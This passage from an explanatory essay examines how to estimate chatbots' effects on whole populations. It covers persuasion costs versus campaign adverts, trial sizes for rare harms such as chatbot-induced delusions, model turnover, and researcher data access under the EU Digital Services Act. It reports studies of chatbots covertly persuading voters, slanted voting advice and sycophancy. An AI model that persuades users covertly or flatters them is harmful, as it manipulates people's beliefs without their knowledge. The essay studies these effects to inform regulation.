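The first six cases use random assignment, but their participants were people who take paid surveys, voters who answered an email, or patients of one hospital, and these groups don't represent everyone else. The Claude study comes closest to a random sample of ordinary use, but it has no comparison group.

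The effects also can't be ranked by size. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with one day without it, while a single overt conversation moved attitudes to basic income by 0.36 SD compared with a chat about autumn. The outcomes, comparisons and periods differ, so averaging the two numbers would not estimate any actual effect.

### Adding up the groups

To estimate an effect on a whole population, researchers can divide it into groups, such as age bands, and add up their contributions:

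population effect = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × share of the group exposed × average effect per exposed person)

A population estimate has to define "exposed" the same way the study did. If the study measured the effect of a nine-minute argument with a chatbot, the estimate should count people who have such an argument, not everyone with the app on their phone.

In this invented example, a chatbot argues for a policy whenever users ask about it.

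| Group | Share of voters | Share exposed | Effect per exposed person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow politics closely | 20% | 30% | 1 point | 0.06 points |
| Rarely follow politics | 80% | 2% | 10 points | 0.16 points |
| All voters | 100% | 7.6% | | 0.22 points |

A survey experiment that assigned the conversation to a representative sample would find an average effect of 8.2 points (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10). Applying that figure to every voter would overstate the population effect 37 times. Multiplying it by the overall exposure of 7.6% is better, but still gives 0.62 points, almost three times too much. The people who are easiest to persuade are the least likely to have the conversation, and multiplying two averages ignores this. With both averages taken over the whole population, the exact relationship is

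population effect = average exposure × average effect + covariance of exposure and effect

The covariance here is negative, at −0.40 points. It is positive when the people most exposed are also the most easily affected, as might happen with distressed users who turn to a chatbot every night. If the two effects in the table were swapped, the population effect would be 0.62 points, but multiplying the averages would give only 0.21.

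Exposure and susceptibility therefore have to be measured in the same groups, but data on the two usually come from different sources. Companies know who has which conversations but rarely publish this by group, while academics measure effects on volunteers whose ordinary chatbot use they can't see. The two kinds of data are easy to match by age, but matching them by loneliness or strength of prior belief, which may matter more, requires surveying people about those traits.

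In a survey before the May 2026 local elections in the United Kingdom, nearly 5% of voters said they had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote, according to Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*. Nobody has measured how many of their votes the advice changed. If it hypothetically changed one in five, that would be about 1% of all votes, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

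### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues, the team that compared chatbots with campaign adverts, included exposure by putting a price on it. Their calculation is

cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ share of contacts persuaded

In the first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for lower tuition fees for immigrants in the country illegally by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later. The researchers assumed that, outside a survey, the chatbot would have all of this lasting effect and adverts would have 1% of it.

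| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, reached through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advert on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view of an advert, so it has to persuade at least 48 times as many people per contact to be cheaper per person persuaded. In the survey, the two were about equally persuasive. The chatbot's advantage therefore comes entirely from the assumption about how much of the effect remains outside a survey. Adverts would be cheaper than every chatbot in the table if they kept just over 2% of their effect, and the median expert expected them to keep 14%.

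The estimate of $100 per persuaded voter also depends on the price of adverts. The figure of $50 per thousand views comes from campaign professionals who had worked on the 2024 election. Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16, even if adverts kept only 1% of their effect. Chen and colleagues chose cautious figures for adverts, which is sensible when testing whether adverts can compete, but makes the $100 closer to an upper limit than a best guess. A "persuaded voter" here is somebody who changed their answer about tuition fees, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone voted differently.

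Reaching more people is harder still. Prolific, the survey company the researchers used, had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters, if people who click on adverts were as persuadable as survey participants. Transcripts suggest they were less persuadable, since survey participants engaged more with the chatbot. The advert also came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign.

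A company that already has the users faces none of these obstacles, so a regulator can learn little from the calculation about the risk from a slanted assistant.

### Serious harm to a few people

An average effect near zero can also hide rare but severe harm. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and leaves one in 10,000 of them, or 100,000 people, with a delusion that lowers their well-being by 50 points on a 100-point scale. If it has no effect on anyone else, average well-being falls by 0.005 points, which is too small a change for any survey to detect.

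Researchers have to count such cases directly, and this takes very large samples. Suppose a harm normally affects 1 person in 10,000 over some period, and a chatbot raises that to 2. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.0002. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and each p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. So

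n = 7.84 × (0.00009999 + 0.00019996) ÷ 0.00000001 ≈ 235,000

Even with 235,000 people in each group, the trial would have only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. It would need more than four times as many people as Prolific has active American users. The covert persuasion experiment had 1,422 people in its treatment group. At a rate of 2 in 10,000, the chance that the group included at least one case is about 25%.

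A trial among people at high risk can be much smaller. If the harm normally affects 1% of them and a chatbot raises that to 2%, the trial needs about 2,300 people per group by the same formula. Researchers could not ethically give these people a chatbot they suspect is dangerous, but they could randomly offer some existing users a more cautious version and monitor everyone closely. The result would apply only to people recognized as being at risk.

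Legislators mostly have case reports to work from. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes documented emotional and relational harms among adults and minors, generally involving people who turned to chatbots for intimacy or mental health support. It calls these harms "correlated with chatbots" and notes that scientific evidence on minors is limited. Researchers can use case reports to describe a harm and choose which users to study first, but not to determine whether the harm became more common, because the reports leave out people who used a chatbot without harm and people who were harmed in the same way without using one.

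### When the tested model is replaced

A trial of that size takes long enough that the company may replace the chatbot before the trial ends. In the 2025 study of persuasion costs, neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people more than campaign videos did. Only a few months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four newer models against a shorter video on the same tuition policy. The models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video.

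The new comparison between chatbots and the video is sound because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. The reason the result changed is less clear. The newer chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the later of the two earlier experiments, and they had different instructions. Longer arguments may explain some of the improvement.

Findings about how to persuade people can also go out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that instructing chatbots to rely on facts and evidence worked best. But when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 that instruction, it moved people by 11.0 points, compared with 20.4 when they simply told it to persuade. The instruction seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, though the estimates for Claude are too imprecise to be sure. A policymaker who assumed the first result applied to all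 chatbots would have been wrong about GPT-5. The GPT-5 experiment took place in early November 2025, and Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 4.5, later that month.

Users also change over time. They may learn to discount flattery, or come to trust a chatbot that has given them correct tax advice. To separate changes in people from changes in models, researchers could include the same old model in each new experiment. If its effect stayed the same while newer models had larger effects, the increase would probably be due to the models. Companies often withdraw old models, so researchers would need one they can store and run themselves.

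### When everyone uses a chatbot

Individual trials compare people with and without a chatbot while other people's use stays the same, so they can miss effects that depend on how many others use one.

Suppose 100 people apply for jobs at companies that will interview ten of them. Researchers give 50 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot that improves their applications. Seven of those 50 get an interview, compared with three of the other 50, so the trial correctly finds that the chatbot raises an applicant's chances by 8 percentage points. If all 100 then use it, there are still only ten interviews, so the average benefit is zero.

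Other effects appear only when many people use a tool. In the browser experiment on Google's AI summaries, people clicked on fewer ordinary results when they saw the summaries. A newspaper can lose one person's clicks without harm, but it might close if most of its readers stopped visiting. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* raises this concern. If it is right, looking for information without a chatbot would also get worse, because there would be less reporting to find. A two-week trial can't detect this because both groups have the same newspapers.

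Errors in voting advice matter more when everyone gets the same ones. Friends who give bad voting advice tend to err in different directions, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Erikson describes a test by the Dutch data protection authority in which popular chatbots greatly over-recommended two of the country's 15 parties. Even if such advice had only a small effect on each voter, the effects would add up.

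In the population formula, the effect per exposed person would then depend on how many others are exposed. To measure this, researchers could randomize whole schools or workplaces and vary how many people in each get access, much as the hospital trial looked for spillovers among each physician's patients. But 40 schools with 40,000 pupils provide closer to 40 independent observations than to 40,000. For national newspapers, elections and job markets, researchers have to compare countries or periods, with the same problems as the studies of Italy's ban.

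### Matching the study to the decision

A regulator deciding whether to restrict a feature needs an experiment that randomizes that feature and keeps everything else the same. The regulator can infer from the experiment with live chats about quarrels that changing a chatbot from approving to critical makes people more willing, on average, to say they should make peace. But the regulator can't infer that removing the approving chatbot would have the same effect, because the experiment had no group without a chatbot.

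Limiting access is a different decision, which requires comparing chatbots with whatever people would use instead. The hospital trial suggests that if a similar hospital stopped sending patients the link, more visits would end in a prescription. The deactivation experiment included only regular users, so it isn't evidence that keeping chatbots from teenagers who have never used one would make them less lonely.

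Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving any voting advice in March 2026. Erikson objects that tools such as online voting quizzes mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, so a ban may leave other voters with no advice. Researchers could test this by randomly offering voters a chatbot, a quiz or nothing, then measuring how well their choices match their stated priorities.

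Conversation logs are the right source for measuring how common risky conversations are, provided that people check a sample of the flags. Anthropic's September 2026 figures suggest that requests for advice on whom to vote for were rare in the week they covered. Anthropic's estimate that 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality doesn't show how many users were harmed, because it counts conversations and measures only the potential for harm.

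The best evidence on whether a rule or an update worked comes from applying it to a random group first. Suppose a company gives a random half of its users an update meant to reduce sycophancy, and they later report fewer decisions they regret than the other half. The company can reasonably infer that the update helped. But a drop in flagged conversations in the month a law took effect would not be enough to credit the law, because the company may also have changed its model or its classifier. Repeating a test like the Dutch one, with the same invented voters, would show whether an update had changed the advice, but not whether it had changed any votes.

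### What the law lets researchers see

Most of these studies need data or access that only companies have. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get such data from the largest online services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of them. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, minors and users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

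It is unclear how far the designation covers conversations. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine but also calls it a "hybrid service". Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of an election, where a request for the names of local candidates should fall under the law but a discussion of which one to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too. Until the Commission or a court settles this, researchers can't be sure of getting data on the conversations most likely to affect beliefs.

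Article 40 of the law, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, lets regulators require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. It also lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study risks to society or the measures companies take against them. Other researchers can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. This public data is useful for studying social networks but less so for chatbots, because few chatbot conversations are public.

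The process for getting access to non-public data has been slow so far. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September 2026, a conference speaker reported that regulators had approved none, according to Bruns's notes on the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request for access.

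In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Their team applied on the day the application portal opened, and nearly four months later the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven grounds. Among other things, the regulator found that the team members, who worked full time at universities, had not proved they qualified as researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that applicants should treat the process as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

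Even a successful application would give researchers only existing records, not a new experiment. The most useful records may come from experiments that companies have already run, because these include a comparison group, which ordinary logs lack. Companies constantly test new features on random groups of users, and Bruns notes that researchers asked for data on these tests while the EU was drawing up the access rules.

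In the United States, duties to report on chatbots come mainly from the states. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. An increase in referrals could mean more users, better detection or more distress. To tell these apart, researchers would need at least the number of users and a stable definition of a referral. They would also need a comparison group to learn whether chatbots had caused any of the distress.

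None of these laws makes companies run randomized trials, and no government appears to have proposed a general requirement that they do. Erikson recommends independent audits of voting advice, with funding and data access for universities or civil society groups. An audit can show that the advice is inaccurate or slanted, but not how many people follow it.

### Objections about privacy and cost

Privacy is the most serious objection to wider access. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and removing names does little to protect someone whose conversation describes a rare disease in a small town. According to Bruns, companies argued during the debate over the EU rules that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, although the same companies sell data to paying customers. That makes the companies' argument less convincing, but it doesn't address the concerns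 of users who object both to selling their data and to sharing it with researchers.

Many policy questions require only counts and averages. Anthropic's pilot program gave outside teams nothing more, so they could not read the conversations to check how Claude had sorted them. To allow such checks, a company could ask a random sample of users for permission to let vetted researchers read their conversations on a secure computer. The check would be imperfect because some users would refuse, and they might be the people with the most sensitive conversations. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue in *Seeing in the dark* that regulators should interpret researchers' rights under Article 40 broadly.

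Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that contracts will prevent researchers from sharing sensitive data beyond their own team, so reviewers can't repeat the analysis. A second vetted team could repeat it on the same secure computer if the law or the contract allowed.

The other objection is cost. Universities have to pay for lawyers and data security, and a single regulator, Ireland's, handles most applications because most of the largest services have their European base there. Almost no research budget could cover a trial with 470,000 recruited participants. But a company can create a comparison group cheaply by delaying an update for some of its users. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. Holding an update back from a random 1% of them would create a comparison group of nearly 1.6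 million, almost seven times as large as needed to detect a rise from 1 to 2 cases in 10,000.

Measuring the outcome would cost more than creating the groups, because delusions and broken marriages don't appear in a company's records unless users mention them. The company would have to survey users or, with their consent, link their accounts to health records. If it followed only a tenth of the comparison group in these ways, the trial would be too small. Delaying an update also leaves some people with an older version that may be more dangerous. Medical trials face the same problem, and an independent committee can stop them early if one group is clearly doing worse.
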